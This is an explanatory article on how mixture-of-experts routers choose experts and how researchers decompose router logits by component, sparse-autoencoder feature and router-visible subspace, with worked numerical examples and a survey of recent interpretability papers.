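# Explaining why a mixture-of-experts router chose an expert: features, attention heads and earlier layers

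## How a router picks experts and what an explanation of its choice must say

A mixture-of-experts language model leaves most of its parameters unused for any given token (a word or a piece of one). An ordinary ("dense") transformer, the architecture behind current language models, sends every token through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with several parallel ones, called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few of them to process each token. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024).

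Developers build mixture-of-experts models mainly to save computation. The routing also appeals to researchers who study the inner workings of trained networks, because at each mixture-of-experts layer the model makes a discrete choice that anyone with the weights can record. The record doesn't include the reason for the choice, so researchers have to work it out from the router's input and weights.

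### One token through one layer

To process "bank" in "She sat on the river bank", the model first looks up the token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one learned vector for each vocabulary entry. That vector starts the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later attention layer and expert layer adds its output. "Bank" starts from the same vector in a sentence about loans, so later layers must add the information that separates the two meanings.

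An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens through several heads. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier tokens and adds a weighted sum of vectors derived from them to the residual stream at the current position. For example, a head that puts its weight on "river" can add information about water to the stream at "bank".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, write one block of the model as a sum:

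stream out = stream in + attention output + expert-layer output

The router reads the stream between the two additions. The attention layer of its own block has already contributed by then, and the experts of its own block have not. Before the reading comes a normalisation step, which divides the stream *h* by its root mean square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant *γ*:

*x* = *γ* ⊙ *h* / RMS(*h*)

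The router is usually a single matrix with one row per expert. The row *w*ₑ is the router weight vector of expert *e*, and its dot product with *x* gives that expert's router logit:

*s*ₑ = *w*ₑ · *x*

Some routers also add a bias, a learned constant for each expert, to this product. Top-k selection then runs the *k* experts with the highest logits and skips the rest. A softmax (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the total) turns logits into positive weights *g*ₑ, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs to the stream:

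*y* = Σ *g*ₑ *E*ₑ(*x*), over the selected experts

Models differ in whether they apply the softmax to all the experts or only to the chosen ones. Suppose four experts have logits 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. OLMoE, an open model (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024), applies the softmax to all four, giving the top two weights of 0.61 and 0.22. Mixtral applies it only to the top two, giving 0.73 and 0.27. This difference affects how much each chosen expert adds to the stream, but not which experts run, because softmax keeps the order of the logits. An explanation of the choice can therefore use differences between the raw logits. An expert runs if its selection margin, which is its logit minus the one it must beat, is positive.

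In another design, expert choice, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the sequence, so which experts process a token depends partly on the other tokens competing for the same places. The models below all use token choice, where each token's own router logits determine its experts, which makes the choice much easier to explain.

### The models that researchers have studied

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per expert layer | k | Residual width |
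|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 2,880 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 2,048 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 4,096 |

The gpt-oss-20b row comes from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the Mixtral row comes from Jiang and colleagues. The Qwen3-30B-A3B counts come from the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its width comes from a Hugging Face configuration file for a Qwen3 model with the same numbers of layers and experts, so that figure is a little less certain. Muennighoff and colleagues give OLMoE's expert counts, and Li and colleagues give its depth and the whole DeepSeek-V2-Lite row. Dashes mark widths without a confirmed figure.

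Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite has an ordinary feed-forward network in its first layer and adds two shared experts to each later layer. The shared experts run for every token, so their selection needs no explanation.

The number of expert combinations a router can choose from depends on the model. In each layer, a Mixtral router picks one of 28 possible pairs, a gpt-oss-20b router picks one of 35,960 sets of four, and an OLMoE router picks one of about 4.4 billion sets of eight.

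### Why training has to spread the load

A router trained only to predict text tends to end up using just a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early on also gets more training, which leads the router to send it still more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any countermeasure, its first expert layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some of them, and the others remained "dead weights" that took up memory.

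The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective:

*L* = *N* · Σ *f*ₑ *P*ₑ

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ₑ the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert *e*, and *P*ₑ the routing probability it received over the batch. The sum grows when the same few experts receive both many tokens and high probability, so training pushes the router to spread tokens more evenly. With a weight of 0.01 on this penalty, Muennighoff and colleagues got lower training and validation loss than without it.

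The load-balancing penalty makes a router's choices harder to explain because it shapes the router's weights without regard to the meaning of the text. Some kinds of token may have ended up with an expert largely because that expert had room. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch covers few subjects, since a single document mostly stays on one, so spreading the batch evenly forces tokens on the same subject out to many experts. The Qwen Team computes the penalty over the global batch, and says it does so to encourage experts to specialise.

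The balancing pressure exists only during training. In the finished model, the router computes its dot products and picks the experts with the highest scores. The routing patterns learned under that pressure seem to last, though. When Muennighoff and colleagues switched the penalty off while tuning OLMoE to follow instructions, the imbalance they measured on the instruction data barely changed, from 12.22 to 12.16.

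### Reading a vector: probes, features and the vocabulary

The gpt-oss-20b router takes a vector of 2,880 numbers as input, and there is no reason to expect any one of them to stand for something a person would recognise. Researchers have three main ways to interpret such a vector.

One method is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a property from the vector, such as whether the token is a verb or sits inside a LaTeX formula. If the probe works on new text, the property is linearly readable, meaning that some weighted sum of the coordinates separates the cases. That alone doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) limit the probe to a few neurons, or even one, to measure how widely a network spreads a concept across its neurons.

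Concepts are usually spread across many neurons or coordinates, and the standard explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and keeping the directions nearly at right angles. This works because only a few concepts apply to any one token, so the interference stays small. As a result, a single neuron or coordinate responds to several unrelated concepts.

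A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a separate network that researchers train on a model's internal vectors after the model is finished. The encoder turns a vector *v* into a much longer list of activations *z*, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

*z* = TopK(*W*_enc(*v* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*v̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre

In this version, the TopK step enforces sparsity by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero. This step is separate from the router's own top-k selection. Training minimises the squared distance between *v* and *v̂*. Each entry of *z*, together with its column of *W*_dec, is a feature. The entry gives the feature's strength on this token, and the column gives the direction it contributes. Ideally, a feature stands for one concept. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained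 autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which 32 are active per token. For gpt-oss-20b, they used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active per token.

The rebuilt vector never matches exactly. The usual measure of the dictionary error, the part that the autoencoder misses, is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = mean of ‖*v* − *v̂*‖² / mean of ‖*v* − *v̄*‖², where *v̄* is the average vector

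Zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means no better than always guessing the average. Lasy and colleagues report values from 0.007 to 0.218 for OLMoE, and from 0.19 to 0.23 for layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b, the worst of the layers they used in that model. At that layer, the reconstruction loses about a fifth of the variance, which is a lot. Even a low value offers limited reassurance, because the measure averages over all directions, while a choice between two experts may depend on just one.

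The third way to explain a router's choice uses the model's own vocabulary. The unembedding matrix turns the final normalised residual stream into one score per possible next token. Each token's unembedding vector, each row of the embedding matrix and each router weight vector has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so one can take dot products between any of them and see which tokens score highest. Researchers also apply the unembedding to vectors from the middle of the network, a method known as the logit lens. Herbst and colleagues caution that its results are noisy in early layers, where the stream is still far from its output form.

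### Why a linear router invites explanation

A router can be seen as a stack of linear probes, one per expert. An ordinary probe is trained on human labels to detect a known property, and its success doesn't show whether later computation uses that property. A router's weight vectors are learned without human labels, according to what helps the model, and the model uses their outputs to choose experts. We therefore know that the model uses the property each vector detects, but not what that property is.

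Linearity also limits what the router can do. Each logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates of *x*, plus the bias if there is one, so expert *a* gets a higher logit than expert *b* exactly when (*w*ₐ − *w*_b) · *x* exceeds a fixed threshold, which is zero for a router without biases. Suppose an expert would help with tokens that are in code or in quotation marks, but not with tokens that are in both or neither. No weighted sum of those two properties can score the two wanted cases above the two unwanted ones. The router can use the combination only if an earlier component has already computed it and represented it as its own direction in *x*. Any information a logit depends on must therefore be present in *x* in a form that a weighted sum can use. The experts don't have this constraint, because their feed-forward networks are nonlinear.

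The router's linear last step only partly explains its choice. The direction that a router reads may be algebraically simple but not match any concept we have a name for. The router's input also needs explaining, since nonlinear attention layers and experts computed most of it.

### Three questions that need different answers

People who say that they have "interpreted an expert" may mean quite different things:

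- Why did this token go to this expert?
- What does the router select this expert for in general?
- What does the expert do once it runs?

An accurate description of a router's general behaviour may explain little about a single choice. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral often sends the word "self" in Python code to the same expert, and that in layer 15 neighbouring tokens share their first-choice expert roughly a quarter of the time, compared with one time in eight by chance. Neither finding shows whether the token's own embedding, an attention head or an earlier expert raised the chosen expert's logit in a given case. The router can pick the same expert for two tokens for unrelated reasons.

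A selected expert can also have little effect. Herbst and colleagues note that it may output a vector close to zero, so when they look for text that characterises an expert, they rank passages by the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. The resulting labels describe where an expert has a large effect rather than where the router selects it. One of their test sentences is "We need to address the elephant in the room". The expert under test should run at the word "the" and raise the score of "room". "Completes a stock phrase" would be a fair description of that effect, but it would not explain what in the residual stream at "the" made the router select this expert rather than another.

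The question about the single token is the hardest of the three to answer in words, and the router's algebra addresses it most directly. Much of the published evidence is about the general pattern instead. That evidence can still help explain single cases, but a summary of the tokens sent to an expert doesn't give the cause of each choice.

### Four tests for an explanation

The most basic test of an explanation that divides a logit into parts is whether the parts add up to the logit, with any remainder reported. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. A Mixtral logit is by definition the sum of 4,096 products of coordinates and router weights, but listing those products doesn't explain why the router chose an expert.

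An explanation should also predict the router's choices on text that wasn't used to produce the explanation. An average expert in gpt-oss-20b receives one token in eight, so always predicting "not selected" is right 87.5% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report an F1 score, which is zero for that forecast. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted selections that happened) with recall (the share of actual selections that were predicted).

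An explanation must also be readable. A prediction based on thousands of feature activations may be accurate but opaque, so someone has to put the reason into words and check that a reader can use them to predict which tokens the expert will receive. The reader is usually a second language model. In a small comparison, Lasy and colleagues found that their model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

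An explanation can be readable and predict the router's choices well but still identify the wrong cause. Suppose a feature for legal vocabulary and a feature for long formal sentences nearly always occur together, and the router weight vector aligns only with the one for sentence length. "Legal text" would be a readable description and a good predictor, but deleting the legal feature would not change the choice. To catch this, a researcher has to remove the supposed cause, run the router again and check whether it chooses a different expert. Changing only the router's input tests a direct contribution, while removing a component and rerunning every later layer measures its total effect, which can be larger or smaller than the direct contribution, or opposite in sign.

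## Splitting a router logit into parts: the algebra and a worked example

A router weight vector *w* acts as a probe on the router's input *x*. If *x* = *p* + *q*, then the logit *w* · *x* equals *w* · *p* + *w* · *q*, where each term is the amount that part of the input contributes. The residual stream is a sum by construction, so the only complication is the normalisation step before the router.

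### The split by component

When the router of layer ℓ reads the residual stream, the stream holds the token embedding *t*, the attention outputs *a* of every layer up to and including ℓ, and the expert-layer outputs *m* of every layer before ℓ:

*h* = *t* + (*a*₁ + … + *a*_ℓ) + (*m*₁ + … + *m*_ℓ₋₁)

The normalisation divides this sum by RMS(*h*), a single number that depends on all the parts together. Li and colleagues get round this by freezing it. They compute RMS(*h*) once, from the complete stream, and divide every part by that same number, which keeps the parts in the same proportions as in the router's actual input. A component *c* then has the scaled contribution

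*ĉ* = *γ* ⊙ *c* / RMS(*h*)

and the router logit is a sum of dot products, one per component, plus the router's bias if it has one:

*s*ₑ = Σ *w*ₑ · *ĉ* + *b*ₑ

Each term *w*ₑ · *ĉ* is the direct contribution of one component to the logit of expert *e*.

Li and colleagues call the logit "approximately decomposable", and Herbst and colleagues use similar wording for the same technique applied to the model's output scores. The sum is exact, but a term only approximates how much the logit would fall without that component, because removing the component would also change RMS(*h*). In practice, a small remainder can also appear. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) splits the margin between candidate answers this way in two language models, a Qwen model and SmolLM3. The parts matched the models' own margins with mean errors of 0.045 and 0.048 nats, the natural-logarithm units of a difference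 between logits.

An attention layer's contribution can be split further into a part for each head, and each head's part into a part for each source token. This makes it possible to compute how much "river" adds to an expert's logit at "bank" through a single head. An earlier expert layer's contribution can likewise be split into a part for each selected expert. Li and colleagues also write out how to split each expert into single neurons, but leave the use of this split to later work.

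A router logit in the last layer of OLMoE splits into 377 terms: the embedding, 256 attention heads and 120 earlier experts (eight in each of 15 layers). Splitting the heads by source token at the end of a 32-token passage raises the count above 8,000. A list this long is a useful explanation only if a few terms dominate it, which isn't guaranteed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* reports that, for the answer margin in the Qwen model, 14 heads carried half of the direct swing between answers, but it took 46 to reach 80%.

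The split assigns each part of the logit to the last component that wrote it into the token's stream. For example, an early expert might add the information that the text is about water to the stream at "river", and a later head might copy this to "bank". At "bank", the split assigns the whole contribution to the head and none to the expert, because the expert wrote to a different token's stream. The split also takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the head attended to "river".

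### Only differences between experts count

Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit of every expert in a layer. The ranking of the experts stays the same. The softmax weights also stay the same, because the factor *e*⁵ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Li and colleagues prove more generally that a component that contributes equally to all the experts has no influence on routing, however large its contribution.

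Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, remove this irrelevant part from the router itself. They subtract the average router weight vector *w̄* from every row:

*w̃*ₑ = *w*ₑ − *w̄*

A centred logit *w̃*ₑ · *x* measures how far expert *e*'s logit is above or below the layer's average. In the four models tested, including OLMoE, the centred routers picked exactly the same experts as the originals, and the models' loss didn't change.

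For a single choice, comparing two experts directly is usually more informative, and the probe to interpret is the difference between their rows, *w*ₐ − *w*_b. Router rows differ from ordinary probes, which have their own thresholds, because the logit a row has to exceed depends on the other rows and changes from token to token.

With top-k selection, one also has to choose which rival expert to compare against. Lasy and colleagues define the threshold for expert *i* as the *k*-th highest logit among all the other experts. This is the highest logit among the unselected experts if expert *i* is selected, and the lowest logit among the selected experts if it isn't. In OLMoE, where *k* is 8, all eight selected experts therefore have the same rival, the expert ranked ninth.

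Labzin and colleagues instead use a single gap per token, the logit gap between the experts ranked *k* and *k* + 1. They prove that the set of selected experts can't change if every centred logit moves by less than half this gap. An error of a given size may therefore change the selected experts at one token but not at another.

### A worked example

The example layer has three experts, a residual stream of three coordinates, no biases and *k* = 1. The router weight vectors are A = (2, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 1) and C = (1, 1, 0). Three components have written to the stream, and their contributions below are already scaled by the frozen normaliser.

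| Component | Scaled contribution | A | B | C | A − C | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Attention head | (0.1, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Earlier expert | (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Sum | (1.0, 0.6, 0.5) | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Expert A has the highest logit, 2.0, and runs. The embedding supplies half of that logit, but this share overstates the token's role in the choice, because the embedding also raises the logit of C, the closest rival, by 0.7. The embedding therefore adds only 0.3 to A's margin over C, while the earlier expert adds 0.5.

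Removing components while keeping the normaliser fixed confirms this. Without the earlier expert, the input becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.3) and the logits become 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3, so C runs instead of A. Without the embedding, the logits are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, so A still runs, by a margin of 0.1. Removing a component drops A from first place exactly when the component contributes more to A's margin over another expert than the margin itself. The earlier expert contributes 0.5 to A's margin over C, which is only 0.4, while the embedding contributes less than the full margin over both B and C.

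Against B, the order of importance is different, because the embedding contributes 0.8 to the 0.9 margin and the earlier expert contributes 0.7. An explanation of why the router chose A should therefore name the rival expert. The strongest rival can also change when contributions are removed. Without the embedding and the earlier expert, only the head's contribution remains, and the logits for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. The A − C margin correctly predicts that A loses its place, but it doesn't show that B, originally ranked last, takes it.

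The attention head's unadjusted contribution to A is misleading. Li and colleagues say that a component with a positive score promotes an expert and one with a negative score inhibits it. The head's score for A is positive, at 0.2, but the head adds more to both of the other experts, so it lowers A relative to them. After centring, its contribution to A is −0.33. The sign rule is reliable only for centred contributions or margins, which matters when reading averages of raw positive and negative scores.

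Li and colleagues measure a component's influence on a whole layer by the variance of its scores across the experts. This measure ignores any shift common to all the experts, since such a shift does not affect the choice, and it grows with the square of the component's length. In the example, the variances are 0.109 for the embedding, 0.087 for the earlier expert and 0.062 for the head. The embedding has the highest variance, yet removing it does not change the choice. This can happen because variance weighs every expert in the layer equally, including those with no chance of running, while the choice at one token depends on the few experts near the cut-off. Variance is therefore better suited to surveying many tokens than to explaining the choice at one.

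If the head attends to two source tokens, its row can be split again. Suppose "river" supplies (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) of the head's output and "the" supplies (0, 0.1, 0.1). They contribute −0.3 and −0.1 to the A − C margin, so most of the head's contribution towards C comes from "river".

### The split by feature

The component split shows where the margin came from, such as +0.5 from an earlier expert, but not what the vectors mean. Researchers can get closer to a reason in words by splitting the same vector into the features of a sparse autoencoder.

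If the autoencoder was trained on the router's normalised input, then *x* = Σ *z*_f *d*_f + *b*_pre + *ε*. Here *z*_f is the activation of feature *f*, *d*_f its decoder direction, *b*_pre the autoencoder's constant vector and *ε* the dictionary error. Taking the dot product with the router weight vector gives

*s*ₑ = Σ *z*_f (*w*ₑ · *d*_f) + *w*ₑ · *b*_pre + *w*ₑ · *ε* + *b*ₑ

A feature's direct contribution to an expert's logit is its activation times the dot product of its direction with the expert's router row, *w*ₑ. For the margin between experts *a* and *b*, the difference *w*ₐ − *w*_b replaces *w*ₑ. The dot product depends only on weights, so it can be computed without running the model on any text. The activation depends on the token, so even a feature perfectly aligned with an expert's row contributes nothing at a token where it is inactive.

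Many autoencoders are trained on the stream before normalisation. The formula still holds if *γ* ⊙ *w*ₑ replaces *w*ₑ and everything except the router's bias is divided by the frozen RMS(*h*). The autoencoder's position matters more. Lasy and colleagues take their vectors from the stream before each layer's attention block, but the router reads the stream after that block. An exact account then needs another term for the attention output of the router's own layer. This term can be large, as Li and colleagues find that attention layers in OLMoE usually influence the router of their own block the most.

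Lasy and colleagues estimate a feature's effect on the margin with a gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate of the input:

*c*_if = *z*_f *d*_f · ∇*m*ᵢ(*x*)

They write the router as acting directly on *x*, without normalisation. Under that assumption, the gradient is expert *i*'s row minus the row of the rival at the threshold, and the estimate equals the feature's direct contribution. They note that the estimate leaves out the dictionary error and the possibility that removing a feature puts a different rival at the threshold.

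Two features, with no constant vector, can approximate the input of the worked example, (1.0, 0.6, 0.5). One has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 0.9, and the other has direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 0.7. Together they give (0.9, 0.7, 0), so the dictionary error is (0.1, −0.1, 0.5).

| Part | A − C | A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature (1, 0, 0) at 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Feature (0, 1, 0) at 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
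| Dictionary error | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The error accounts for 17% of the vector's squared length but half of the A − C margin. Nearly all of the error lies along the third coordinate, which does not affect the comparison between A and C. The rest of the error, about 1% of the vector's squared length, accounts for the error's entire 0.2 contribution to the margin.

The rebuilt vector still selects A, with 1.8 against 1.6 for C. Checking only whether the reconstruction picks the right expert would therefore reveal no problem, even though no feature accounts for half of the margin. The right choice was also not guaranteed. The row difference has length 1.41 and the error 0.52, so an error of this length could have contributed anything between −0.73 and +0.73 to the margin. The guarantee from Labzin and colleagues narrowly fails here too, because the error moves two of the centred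 logits by exactly 0.2, which is half the original gap between first and second place.

The useful number is therefore *ε* projected onto the differences between router rows that determine actual expert choices. Anyone with the model and the autoencoder can compute it for every token. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) uses the same fact about linear routers to separate the part of the residual stream that can affect the router's logits from the part that can't.

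Another weakness of features is that more than one dictionary can rebuild the same vector, which better reconstruction wouldn't fix. A second dictionary might contain the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and rebuild (0.9, 0.7, 0) from activations of 0.7 and 0.2. The reconstruction and the dictionary error are the same as before, but the contributions to the A − C margin are now 0 and 0.2. The choice looks like the narrow result of two strong opposing reasons with the first dictionary, but like the result of one weak reason with the second, where the other feature has no effect on the margin.

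The router's logits depend only on the total, so they can't be used to decide which account is right. Labzin and colleagues prove a related result about the space of directions that a router can read. One can rotate the coordinates of that space freely and compensate in the readout without changing any logit. Choosing between dictionaries therefore requires other grounds, such as how well people can describe their features or how well those descriptions hold up on new text. Real dictionaries do differ in this respect, since Lasy and colleagues got different prediction scores from two autoencoders at the same layers of gpt-oss-20b.

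### What freezing the normaliser hides

Removing a component usually changes the length of the stream, and so the number that every other component is divided by. In the worked example, with all entries of *γ* assumed equal, removing the earlier expert shortens the stream, so the normalisation scales the remaining parts up by a factor of 1.31. The logits become 1.57 for A, 1.31 for B and 1.70 for C, compared with 1.2, 1.0 and 1.3 under the frozen normaliser.

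The ranking is the same in both cases because RMS(*h*) divides the whole input vector, so changing it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number. In a linear router without biases, this can change the margins between experts and their softmax weights, but not their order. The frozen calculation therefore correctly predicts which experts the router would pick if someone edited only its input. It does not predict the total effect, which requires rerunning the layers in between.

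With the normaliser frozen, the components' contributions add up to the A − C margin of 0.4. If the normaliser is free to vary, multiplying each component by the gradient of the margin gives 0.15 for the embedding, −0.54 for the head and 0.39 for the earlier expert, which add up to zero. They have to cancel because enlarging every component by the same factor leaves the router's input unchanged. These figures are still a good guide to the effects of small changes.

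### Biases and routers that aren't linear

A router bias adds a term that doesn't depend on the text. If A's bias is higher than C's, the difference adds the same amount to A's margin over C on every token, and an explanation should list that amount separately. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss describes "a standard linear router projection" and doesn't mention a bias, but two outside sources do. *gptoss run*, a re-implementation posted on Hugging Face, adds one bias per expert before selecting the top four. *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*, a programmer's blog post, lists a router bias for gpt-oss and none for Qwen3's mixture-of-experts models. Both sources are secondhand, but they agree, so splitting a gpt-oss margin without checking the weights for this term would be unwise.

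With router biases, the normaliser can reorder experts, because it rescales the dot products but not the biases. If A has a bias of 0.12 in the worked example and we remove the earlier expert again, A stays ahead of C with the frozen normaliser, at 1.32 to 1.30, but C overtakes A with the recomputed one, at 1.70 to 1.69. Cases this close may be rare, but explanations by small contributions are most likely to go wrong in them.

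DeepSeek-V3, a later and much larger model than DeepSeek-V2-Lite, departs further from the simple picture. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a router that passes each logit through a sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then adds a bias:

selection score = sigmoid(*s*ₑ) + *b*ₑ

During training, a load-balancing procedure raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. The bias affects only which experts run, and the weights on their outputs come from the sigmoid values without the bias. An expert can therefore be selected because its bias was raised and then receive a modest weight.

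A sigmoid alone preserves the ranking of the logits, as softmax does, but when a bias is added to each expert's sigmoid output, a shift common to all the logits can change the ranking. For example, if the logits are 2.0 for A and 1.6 for C, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.83, and a bias of 0.06 on C raises its score to 0.89, which puts it first. If every logit is lower by 2, A scores 0.50 and C scores 0.46 with its bias, so A comes first. A component that contributes equally to all the experts can therefore decide the choice. The logits inside the sigmoid still split exactly, but the parts no longer add up to the margin between selection scores, and centring the rows would discard information that the router uses.

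DeepSeek-V3 also restricts each token to experts on at most four groups of processors. It picks the groups by the scores of the best experts in each. An expert with a high score can therefore go unselected because the others in its group scored poorly, and comparing two rows would not reveal this.

Some models compute the scores with a small multi-layer network instead of a single matrix. The split is then exact only up to the network's first nonlinear step. After that, the effect of one component depends on which others are present, so no single amount can be assigned to each. Li and colleagues' statement that their method also applies to these models can therefore be only partly true.

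## Evidence from geometry: the part of the residual stream a router can read

An OLMoE router multiplies a vector of 2,048 numbers by 64 rows of weights, so most of what the vector contains can't affect its output. At least 1,984 independent directions are at right angles to every row, so moving the vector along any of them changes no logit. Within the remaining 64 dimensions, one direction moves all the logits by the same amount, without changing their ranking. At most 63 independent directions, or 3.1%, can therefore affect which experts run. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts and a vector of 2,880 numbers, the limit is 31 directions, or 1.1%. Router biases don't change these limits because they are constants.

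The three-expert router in the worked example also has an input direction that moves all the logits together. Adding (1, 1, 1) to its input adds 2 to each logit. The input (1.0, 0.6, 0.5) is the sum of (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), which lies along that direction, and (0.3, −0.1, −0.2), which is at right angles to it. The second vector has only 9% of the input's squared length, but on its own it produces logits of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, which give A the same margins as before, 0.4 over C and 0.9 over B.

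Load balancing may push real routers towards a similar arrangement. The hidden states of different tokens share a large component, which could send them all to the same experts. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove that, with a simplified balancing penalty and small logits, training pushes the router to score this shared component equally for every expert. In gpt-oss-20b, they found that routers align less with the shared direction than with the second and third strongest ones. Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced its experts without such a penalty, did not show this pattern. They also used a different optimiser, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

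### The decomposition step by step

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* uses a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, to find the directions that a router can read. The decomposition writes the router matrix *R* as a product of three matrices:

*R* = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* are orthogonal unit vectors in the residual stream. Σ holds a singular value for each one, which measures how far the logits move when the stream moves one unit in that direction. The matching column of *U* gives the pattern of that movement across the experts.

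The next step drops every direction whose singular value is zero. At most *N* columns of *V* remain for *N* experts, and projecting the stream *h* onto them splits it in two:

*h*_vis = *V* *V*ᵀ *h*

*h*_blind = *h* − *h*_vis

Multiplying the stream by *V*ᵀ gives its component along each remaining direction, and multiplying by *V* turns those components back into a full-width vector. This vector is the router-visible part, and the rest of the stream is the router-blind part. Since *R h*_blind = 0 by construction, the split needs no training or data. It is exact for the normalised vector that enters the router.

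The split counts all visible directions equally, although a router responds much more strongly to some than to others. After centring, the three-expert router has two visible directions, (2, −1, −1) and (0, 1, −1), with singular values of 1.73 and 0.58. A step along the first moves the logits three times as far as an equal step along the second. The paper doesn't centre the rows, so its visible part also includes the direction that shifts all the logits together. Without centring, the three-expert router would have no blind part, because its original rows span all three coordinates.

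"Blind" refers to the router of one layer. That layer's experts receive the whole vector, and later routers have different rows, so information in the blind part at layer 10 can still determine which expert is chosen at layer 11.

### What each part contains

The paper applies the split to six models, using two million tokens of web text.

| Model | Experts (maximum visible dimensions) | Residual width | Visible share |
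|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |

Its probes tested each part for three surface properties: the language of the text, the identity of the token (among 100 tokens) and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the probes recovered more about each property from the blind part than from the visible part. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the first and last ones.

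This comparison favours the blind part, which in OLMoE has 31 times as many dimensions as the visible part. Comparing the visible part with a random 64-dimensional subspace would be fairer. If the random subspace revealed as little about language, the result would reflect the visible part's small size rather than the router filtering language out.

Other evidence also supports only a modest reading of the probe results. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, trained decoders that received only the expert choices of gpt-oss-20b at all 24 layers. A decoder working on one token at a time identified well over half of the tokens exactly, and one working on 32-token passages identified about nine in ten. This is compatible with the probe results, because each probe uses only one layer and weak evidence can accumulate across many. But it rules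 out the stronger claim that routing discards token identity. The first layers probably supply a good part of the information about identity. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context, gpt-oss-20b chose largely the same experts for both in its first layer, but fewer of the same ones in later layers.

The evidence on position conflicts more directly. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky and Oseledets, 2025) argues that position plays a crucial role in routing. Both findings could still be right, because the part of the residual stream that the router can read may hold less information about position than the rest, yet enough to decide close choices between experts.

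Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found in *What MoE Routing Controls* that only 3 of 16 middle layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B routed languages differently, though they measured only a single token position. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that promoting middle-layer experts that are often active on English tasks improved performance in other languages by 1–2% across three models. That gain would be hard to explain if middle-layer routing were already the same in every language.

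### How few coordinates matter

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* also argues that routing depends on a small number of large coordinates. Router weights tend to be largest where the stream's values are largest, with an average correlation of about 0.60. A classifier given only the 2% of coordinates with the largest average magnitude predicted the top-ranked expert correctly 30–80% of the time across the six models. In OLMoE, where 2% is about 40 coordinates, it was correct around half the time. With a random 2% of coordinates, accuracy was 1–6%.

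The paper calls these coordinates "causally sufficient" for the choice, but its test doesn't show that. The test trains a new classifier to predict the choice, and that classifier can use any correlation between the large coordinates and the rest. A causal test would set the other 98% to zero and run the model's own router. The paper's firm causal result is algebraic. Changing the blind part of a router's input can't change its logits.

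### Single experts and paths

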